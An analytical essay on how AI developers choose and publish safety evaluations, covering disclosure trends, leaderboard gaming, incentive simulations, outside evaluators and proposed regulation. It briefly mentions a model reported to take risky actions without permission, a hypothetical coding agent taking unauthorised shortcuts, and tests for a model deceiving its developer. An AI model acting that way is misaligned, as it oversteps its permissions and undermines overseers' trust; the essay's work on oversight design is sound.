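| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Average score, 2022 | Average score, first nine months of 2025 |
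|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic and other sensitive content | 50% | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The yearly figures combine Reuel and colleagues' quarterly averages and cover 17 models from 2022 and 47 from 2025. Part of the fall could come from a change in who releases models, but some companies also reported less over time. Meta gave detailed bias results for OPT and its first two Llama models, but mentioned bias only vaguely in its latest release in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reporting followed a similar pattern.

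The decline is clearest in reporting on environmental cost, which still averaged only 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias recovered that quarter, from 0.32 to 1.09, higher than in any quarter of 2023 except the first. Only 11 models came out in those three months, so the recovery may not last, but the rise makes it harder to claim that bias testing is steadily declining.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps, since anyone with access to a model can test it for bias or toxic answers. But only the developer knows how much electricity training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluations of working conditions. The public therefore loses most when developers don't report on topics that outsiders cannot test.

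### Why toxicity gets more attention than bias

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who develop or run evaluations. Five worked for companies, and the others for universities, non-profits and a civil society organisation. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". That employee's company considered bias but did not prioritise it, and played it down because of the political climate. An employee of another company called the environment a touchy subject and said companies report nothing about it because they don't want to look bad.

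The fall in environmental reporting fits that explanation, since developers had shown a few years earlier that they could produce the figures. The impact is also harder to estimate because, as one interviewee pointed out, some computing providers won't say where their data centres are. But that doesn't explain why companies used to report more.

Toxic content gets more attention than bias and unequal performance for at least two reasons. A university interviewee said that companies worry about their reputation and already manage toxicity as a corporate risk. Bias and unequal performance have a weaker connection to reputation. An interviewee at a start-up said that testers find toxicity easier to define and measure, at least within one culture.

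A customer who is insulted by a chatbot can post a screenshot that evening. But if the chatbot rates job applications from women slightly lower than otherwise identical ones from men, an employer would have to compare hundreds of matched applications to notice, and most never will. A company that wants to avoid a scandal next week will therefore test for insults first, even if the hiring bias would harm more people.

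The extra attention to toxicity does not prove that reputation drives testing, because a company with no interest in its reputation would have the same technical reason to focus on it. OpenAI's framework similarly favours measurable risks. Even toxicity was missing from half the release reports in the study.

The interviews are better evidence of what motives exist than of how common they are. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, and all ten worked in North America or Europe. The interviewers also showed the interviewees charts of the reporting gaps before asking what had caused the gaps, which may have encouraged critical answers.

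A more basic limit is that Reuel and colleagues rated how much companies disclosed about their tests, not how good the tests were. A company could score a 3 by describing a poor test in great detail. It could also test thoroughly for bias and publish nothing, perhaps on the advice of lawyers who fear that a plaintiff will quote the result. The scores are direct evidence of companies' reputational priorities, since they show what companies are willing to be judged on in public, but only indirect evidence of their testing budgets.

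### Capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks in 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, describes the same imbalance among the leading models. Almost all their developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few do so on benchmarks for safety, fairness and related subjects. According to the trade publication AI News, most cells in the survey's table of these benchmarks are empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 has a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether people can trick a model into giving harmful help.

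An empty cell means only that the developer did not report that public benchmark. Anthropic ran many of its own safety tests on Claude Opus 4.6, and most of them would not fill a cell in such a table. The table is therefore weak evidence that developers fail to test for safety, but much stronger evidence that buyers and journalists cannot compare models on safety as they can on coding.

Developers have more commercial reason to use shared tests for capabilities than for safety. A developer that leads on a coding benchmark wants everyone to run it, because the comparison helps sales. A good safety score wins fewer customers, and a bad one can easily bring bad press if rivals report results on the same test. A developer can avoid that by designing its own test, which may also be a better test, since public questions can leak into training data. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer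 designed its own test to avoid bad press or to measure safety more accurately.

Even published results need checking. The survey's co-chairs write in Stanford HAI's introduction that frontier labs are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

Companies can also be selective about capability scores. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard whose visitors type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena scores each model on its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

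*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The study found that Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best score from many versions of a model inflates the result, even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer submits 20 identical versions, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be about 19 points above the model's true score, while a rival that submits one version gets no such boost.

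Real versions of a model differ in quality as well as luck. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations by Singh and colleagues in which testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the top four models on Arena are now fewer than 25 points apart, down from 97 in 2023. Private testing could therefore decide which company ranks first. If the company releases the winning version, some of its gain in score reflects a better product. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

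The contests are also useful as training data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights shared about 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer with enough of this data can climb the leaderboard by training a model to produce what Arena's visitors like, without making it much better at anything else.

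Singh and colleagues wrote to Arena's operators in November 2024 about differences in how often models appeared in contests. The operators responded the next month with a policy that promised consistent treatment, but the researchers continued to see large differences. The researchers accept that private tests have a proper use, such as keeping an unreleased model anonymous, and think the problems may have built up gradually as the operators made concessions to large companies.

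Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. They disclose this, and they also disclose that Cohere submitted its own private versions to measure the advantage. Their data end in April 2025 and cannot show whether the practice has continued.

Selective publication could distort safety results in the same way. Suppose a biased model has a 20% chance of passing any one bias test by luck. A company that runs five independent tests on it has a 67% chance of getting at least one passing result to publish. Readers can detect this only if they know how many tests the company ran.

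### How published scores attract investment

A high score can bring a company customers, press coverage and funding, some of which it can spend on raising its next score. Dave and colleagues built a computer simulation of this cycle. It contains six competing developers, an organisation that runs benchmarks, 51 groups of consumers, a regulator, four types of funder and a news outlet. Each round represents a month:

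1. Developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work.
2. The evaluator tests the models and publishes a leaderboard.
3. Developers compare their scores with what they expected and revise their beliefs about what each benchmark rewards.
4. Some models cause incidents, and the news outlet covers both the incidents and the scores.
5. Consumers choose models, the regulator responds to incidents, and funders allocate their money.

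Some consumers rely heavily on the leaderboard, and others more on their own experience. A developer's market share and funding then determine its budget for the next month. When the developer decides which abilities to improve, it gives 80% of the weight to what it thinks the benchmarks reward and 20% to what it thinks its customers need.

The benchmarks' weights don't match customers' needs. On average, the benchmarks give reasoning 26% of the weight, although it makes up 18% of customers' needs at the start. By the end, safety makes up about 22% of those needs but gets 15% of the weight. A developer that follows the scores will therefore favour reasoning over safety more than its customers would.

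Dave and colleagues chose these numbers themselves, drawing on surveys of AI use and 2023 benchmarks, and wrote the rules that connect scores to funding. In the rule-based version, funders respond mainly to market share, growth, media coverage and incidents, so scores influence them indirectly. The simulation shows how published scores could draw investment away from safety, but it cannot show that real investors behave this way.

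Its main experiment concerns private test sets. Evaluators often keep questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, which should make the scores a better guide to how satisfied customers will be. When Dave and colleagues made all 13 benchmarks private, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on ten of them. It grew on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, in all ten runs that used language models to play the organisations.

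The reason is that the private questions reward a slightly different mix of abilities. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.6 on medical knowledge. If a public clinical test weights reasoning at 25% and knowledge at 75%, the model's overall score is 0.65. If the private version raises the weight on reasoning to 45%, the score rises to 0.69, although the model is no more useful to a doctor. Developers in the simulation had become stronger at reasoning than at knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded reasoning, so the extra weight on reasoning raised their scores.

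Dave and colleagues call their simulation a source of hypotheses, not predictions. Nobody can observe a real model's true abilities or its users' true satisfaction, so the simulated gaps can't be checked against real ones. The results also depend on details the researchers set by hand. When they included a test of specialist knowledge from the start, the gap on the clinical and legal tests no longer grew in the rule-based runs. The simulation also omits the internal safety tests that developers use when deciding whether to release a model. It still gives evaluators a practical reason to check whether a private test set measures the same abilities as the public one before treating the private scores as more trustworthy.

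A smaller experiment let developers pay for extra submissions and publish their best score, much as some did for free on Arena. In both runs with language models, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly. Apex, the developer that began with the strongest safety record, gained market share while reducing the proportion of its budget spent on safety. Two runs are too few to establish either effect.

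### Whether customers pay for safety

Commercial aims can also lead companies to fund safety tests. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want it to insult customers or reveal their account details, so the bank may refuse to buy a model without evidence that the model won't do either. The developer also wants to protect its own reputation. If these pressures are strong enough, a company that cares only about revenue will run many of the tests that a safety team would choose.

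The university interviewee said toxicity gets attention because companies fear for their reputations, which supports this argument. Businesses are also becoming more demanding in general. Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses with no policy on the responsible use of AI fell from 24% to 11% in 2025.

Reuel and colleagues found that 83% of the release reports they studied had nothing on privacy. Because a leak of personal data can cost a business a great deal, this suggests that customer demand is not driving what developers publish. The lack of reliable methods explains some of the omission, and developers may show results to large customers in confidence. But confidential reports do not help small businesses, or members of the public whose data the model has memorised.

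The recent trend doesn't fit the argument well either. In the same year that more businesses adopted policies, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 to 40. The index covers much more than safety tests, so the drop is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that buyers' policies have not yet forced developers to be more open.

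Buyers can also test AI systems themselves. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that teams assessing AI systems often combine the limited published data with their own internal tests. This testing shows demand for the information, but it also reduces the pressure on developers to provide it. A bank will test for problems that could hurt the bank, and has little reason to find out whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen.

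Concern for reputation may motivate safety work mostly after something has gone wrong. In one run of the simulation by Dave and colleagues, a critical incident cost the leading developer 36 percentage points of market share in a month. In the rule-based version, developers move money into safety after an incident, but that response fades by 60% each month. The researchers built both the market's reaction and the developers' response into the model, so these figures illustrate the incentive but don't measure it. A real company that behaved this way would keep cutting its safety tests during quiet periods, when it still had time to prevent the next incident.

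For commercial reasons, developers are most likely to pay for tests of failures that a customer would notice and could trace to them. They have much less commercial reason to test for harms that fall on outsiders or show up only in statistics, because they receive only part of the value of such tests. Developers do run expensive biology studies that few customers ask for, so other influences must also matter, including their frameworks, the law and the concerns of their own staff. To judge how strong those influences are at a particular company, an outsider can start by looking at the tests that do nothing for sales.

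### Warning signs in a system card

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, and shorter testing periods may account for some of them. A reader who finds several in one card should ask the developer for more information before relying on its safety claims.

- A risk that had its own results in the previous card now gets a sentence or nothing, and the developer doesn't explain why.
- The card states that the company tested for a harm but gives no score, method or number of attempts.
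- The developer doesn't say how many versions or tests it tried before choosing the results it published.
- The scores come from a version of the model, or a set-up, that customers cannot use.
- Capability results appear beside those of rivals, while every safety result comes from a private test that nobody else has run.
- The safety results cover only ordinary use. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned good ratings on one safety benchmark in normal conditions, but that every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.
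- Nothing in the card would embarrass the company. Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 took risky actions without permission is the kind of finding that a card written mainly for customers would leave out.
- The developer promises important results later. Reuel and colleagues found that OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model, by which time many customers had already chosen it.

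## Who should set the priorities, and how to check them

Readers of a system card see only the tests a developer chose to run and publish. To judge that choice, they need to know who made it. A good decision maker knows the model well enough to pick informative tests, loses little if a result delays the launch, and has the power to delay it. None of the main candidates for this role meets all three requirements.

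| Who decides | What they know | What a delay costs them | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product leadership | Customers, rivals and the launch plan | Sales, and possibly their own bonuses | Yes |
| Safety team with its own budget | The model's dangers and the limits of each test | Little directly, though staff may own shares | Only if the company gives them that power |
| Board committee | What managers and auditors report | Complaints from shareholders | Yes, if the board backs it |
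| Outside evaluators | The risks, and as much about the model as the developer lets them see | Little, but a quarrel can cost them future access | No |
| Regulator | Reports from many developers, but less about each model | Little, beyond complaints from industry | In the EU, through a recall order; American regulators have no general power to do so |

### Decisions inside the company

Product leaders can estimate what a week's delay would cost in sales, but they know much less about what a biology trial might reveal. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, who also answers for revenue, then decides whether to release the model or appoints someone else to decide. The board can reverse that decision.

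Chief executives sometimes choose delay, as Dario Amodei did when he postponed the training of Anthropic's next model. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that index funds had to buy the shares the same day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the announcement. It also notes that Anthropic's products kept arriving on schedule. Postponing a training run that customers cannot see is easier than postponing a launch they are waiting for, so this delay is weak evidence of what the company would do ten days before a release.

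A safety team with its own budget can run a biology trial even if the sales team would rather spend the money on a customer trial. Its members may own shares in the company, but that doesn't sway all of them. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* quotes Drake Thomas, a safety employee at Anthropic, as saying he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance that people get through this period alive.

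A company can take back a safety team's budget. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of very capable AI, but it disbanded the team the following May. A safety team can also ask for too much, because it doesn't bear the consequences of the delays its tests cause. A fixed budget helps because the team then has to rank its own tests.

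A board committee can overrule the chief executive, but it meets too rarely to choose individual tests. This is partly why Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve them in advance. A committee is better suited to deciding which questions the company must answer before a launch, and who may delay the launch if the answers are bad. It also needs information that hasn't passed through the managers who want to launch.

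### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to set up such committees. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers:

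- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring and other controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The committee receives reports from the outside evaluators as well as from company staff, which makes it harder for managers to keep bad news from the board.

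The accord does much less about the choice of tests. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has the outside evaluator assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". As in Illinois's yearly audits, the evaluator can confirm that a company ran its planned tests without asking whether it should have planned better ones.

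The companies also agreed to fix problems but did not say whether they would do so before or after a launch. The accord names no common auditor and no testing method, and leaves the signatories to develop standards together. It acknowledges that governments may later turn these steps into law.

### Why outside evaluators need goodwill

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios in July 2026 that companies give evaluators access to unreleased models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks result from this.

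Evaluators' dependence on developers for future access can distort which tests they run as well as what they conclude, even if no developer threatens them. Suppose an evaluator has five days and could either repeat a standard cyber benchmark or look for signs that the model deceives its own developer. The second test could produce an embarrassing headline, and the evaluator hopes to be invited to test the next model. It may therefore choose the benchmark, even if everything it writes is honest.

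Chan's explanation works better for access than for cost. A legal right to test would give evaluators more time and a better connection to the model, but it would not lower the price of the unpublished software flaws that a hard cyber benchmark needs.

### Paid and embedded evaluators

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models, their alignment and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That could pay for many experts and a lot of computing power, but a paid evaluator that displeases a developer can lose a client as well as access to the models. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with developers.

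Anthropic acknowledges the problem. The company said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). If developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the evaluators, an evaluator would not lose its next job for writing a harsh report.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to this arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants evaluators to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. OpenAI's Sam Altman also pledged to give outside evaluators early access.

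The details took another month. In October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then announced terms that give six METR employees company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

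Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| More internal information | Without approval, subject to redactions | None named yet |
| Similar to an employee's | Without approval, subject to redactions | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Its specialists cover one of the most severe risks but have the weakest right to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding that right after the review.

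Embedding evaluators in a company helps them check its priorities mainly because they can learn which tests it decided against. An outsider with access to the model can find out what it does, but not that a safety researcher proposed a three-week trial and a manager turned it down. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. METR had already used internal data and staff interviews to estimate how much Anthropic's research had sped up, which it could hardly have done from published scores.

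Embedding evaluators in an AI company does not give them any power over a launch. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

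Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote, and they address part of his criticism. METR can now publish unwelcome findings. Its embedded team also works separately from METR's other staff, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But six people cannot examine every test at a company of Anthropic's size, the company can still end the arrangement, and the social ties remain. METR can usefully report what it sees, but the terms give it no power to make decisions.

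### Mandatory testing and the power to block

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes that American law should require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the overall pace of progress. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out the tests. Mathur reports that regulators could block a model's release, its internal use or even its training if they found the risk unacceptable.

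This goes further than what Anthropic wanted in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models, backed by fines linked to a company's worldwide revenue. The proposal covered biological risk, cyber risk, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other risks worse. In a companion essay, Amodei compared the scheme to the testing of aircraft. An agency like the Federal Aviation Administration could run the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect private evaluators to do so.

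Under such a law, evaluators would no longer need a developer's goodwill to get access. But licensing alone would not make them independent, because if developers could choose among licensed evaluators, an evaluator could win business by being easy to satisfy. The regulator could prevent that by assigning evaluators itself and repeating some of their tests.

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need for complicated decisions. A regulator may also demand more tests than the risk justifies, because the public will blame it for a disaster it allowed, but few people will notice if it holds up a useful product for six months. Politicians could also use the power to punish a company they dislike. Amodei would limit blocking to the four listed risks and add protections against favouritism. A manager with few experts would then assign them to the risks that can stop a launch,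 so manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice covers, would probably get less attention.

Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing but doubts that it would change much by itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that the major companies already test their models before release, and argues that a company could write a required risk report in a way that defeats its purpose. He wants Anthropic to explain how the tests and audits would constrain companies. The power to block a release is part of the answer, but it does little until someone defines a failing result, because a regulator and a developer would otherwise have to argue about each alarming score as the launch date approached.

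Other critics think the whole approach is too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made some kind of safety law more likely.

### Do strict rules favour large companies?

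Large developers may gain from rules that their smaller rivals struggle to afford. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* also quotes Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, who finds the timing of the calls for a slowdown suspicious. They came as Chinese models, which anyone can download and modify, were undercutting American ones on price. Both accept that the companies' fears are at least partly sincere.

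The companies can reply that the rules would not apply to small firms, new companies or university laboratories. Anthropic's June proposal covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

That addresses the worry about start-ups better than the worry about competition among larger firms. A developer just above the thresholds would still pay a much larger share of its revenue than Anthropic. Downloadable models would also do poorly on any test that counts safeguards in a model's favor, because users can remove a model's refusals. Regulators might have good reason to fail such a model, but companies that sell closed models would benefit.

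Who sets the pass mark matters more than a company's motives in judging whether its proposal would make people safer. The accord therefore deserves more suspicion than the thresholds, because under it six large companies develop the standards for their own tests. Independent experts should set those standards, and smaller developers and the public should be able to comment on them before they take effect.

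### Staff and computing power

Developers have also pointed to the resources they give to safety. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for users. It is now moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders. OpenAI has reportedly moved 5% to 10% of its computing power to safety work.

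These are large commitments, but they reveal little about evaluation. Anthropic's staff are joining projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. An engineer who protects the model from theft can do valuable work without testing what the model can do. OpenAI could use its computing power to train better-behaved models, monitor them or evaluate them. Neither figure shows how many tests the company cancelled for lack of time, or whether the people doing the work can delay a launch.

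Outsiders would learn more from the expert-weeks and computing power that a company spent on each kind of evaluation for each release, and from a list of the tests it considered but dropped. They would also need to know when the company made its plans. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run, so outsiders can't check how long the delay was. Tech Trenches still accepts that there was a delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in an October filing to investors, where false statements carry legal risk. A dated document that exposes a company to penalties for lying is much better evidence than an announcement.

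### A written priority record

Nobody has enough knowledge, independence and power to set priorities alone, so a developer should divide the decision. The board committee can list the questions that need an answer before launch and name the person who can delay it. The safety team can choose the tests for severe risks and pay for them from its own budget. Product leaders can choose the commercial tests and estimate the cost of a delay, while embedded evaluators check everyone's reasoning. Where the law provides for a regulator, the regulator can block a model that fails on the worst risks.

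To check each other, these people need a written record of every important choice, completed before anyone sees a result. Medical researchers register the details of their trials in advance for the same reason. The invented example below is for a coding agent that will launch in ten working days. Its values are rough estimates of each test's value of information.

| Entry | What the developer writes |
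|---|---|
| Decision served | Whether customers may let the agent work for up to two days without approving its actions |
| Aim | Safety |
| Test | 600 one-hour tasks on isolated copies of business systems, each with a shortcut that the user has not authorised |
| Result that would change the decision | No unauthorised actions: launch as planned. In one to five tasks: require approval for risky actions. In six or more: delay the launch and retrain |
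| Cost and value | Three specialists for one week and $60,000 of computing power; estimated value 15 |
| Owner | The head of alignment testing, who can delay the launch unless the board committee overrules her |
| Test dropped, and why | 60 two-day tasks of the same kind, needing four expert-weeks over 15 working days; estimated value 40. It would not finish before the launch |
| Date | Signed the day before testing starts, with a copy to the embedded evaluators |

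A reviewer can start by comparing what each test is worth per expert-week. The chosen test is worth 5 and the dropped test 10, so a shortage of experts cannot explain the choice. If money was not the obstacle either, the choice was made because of the launch date.

She can then check whether the chosen test fits the decision. If the test finds no unauthorised actions in 600 tasks, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5% on one-hour tasks like these. But customers will be able to leave the agent alone for two days. A model that oversteps its permissions only after ten hours of work would pass all 600 tasks, and the company would launch it as planned.

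The reviewer should ask who set the launch date and whether the longer test could have started on an earlier version of the model. Even if it could not, the company may not have to delay the whole launch. It could limit the agent to one hour of unsupervised work until the longer test finishes, so that customers use it only in the way the company has tested.

The early copy also reveals later changes. Suppose the agent takes an unauthorised action in four tasks, and the final version of the record allows an unrestricted launch with up to five such tasks. The evaluators' copy would show that someone had raised the limit from zero. There may be a good reason, such as a fault in some of the tasks, but the person who made the change should have to explain it to the board committee.

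A reviewer can learn more from the records of several launches than from those of one. If the company drops the same test every time because it takes three weeks, it should start the test three weeks earlier or admit that it doesn't intend to run it. The reviewer can also count how often a bad result led to the action written down in advance.

Staff can still get around the system by leaving an awkward proposal out of the record. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with employees, where evaluators could ask researchers what other tests they had wanted to run. For open-ended searches, the developer can instead record how much time it has set aside, who will search, and who must be told the same day if the search finds anything alarming.
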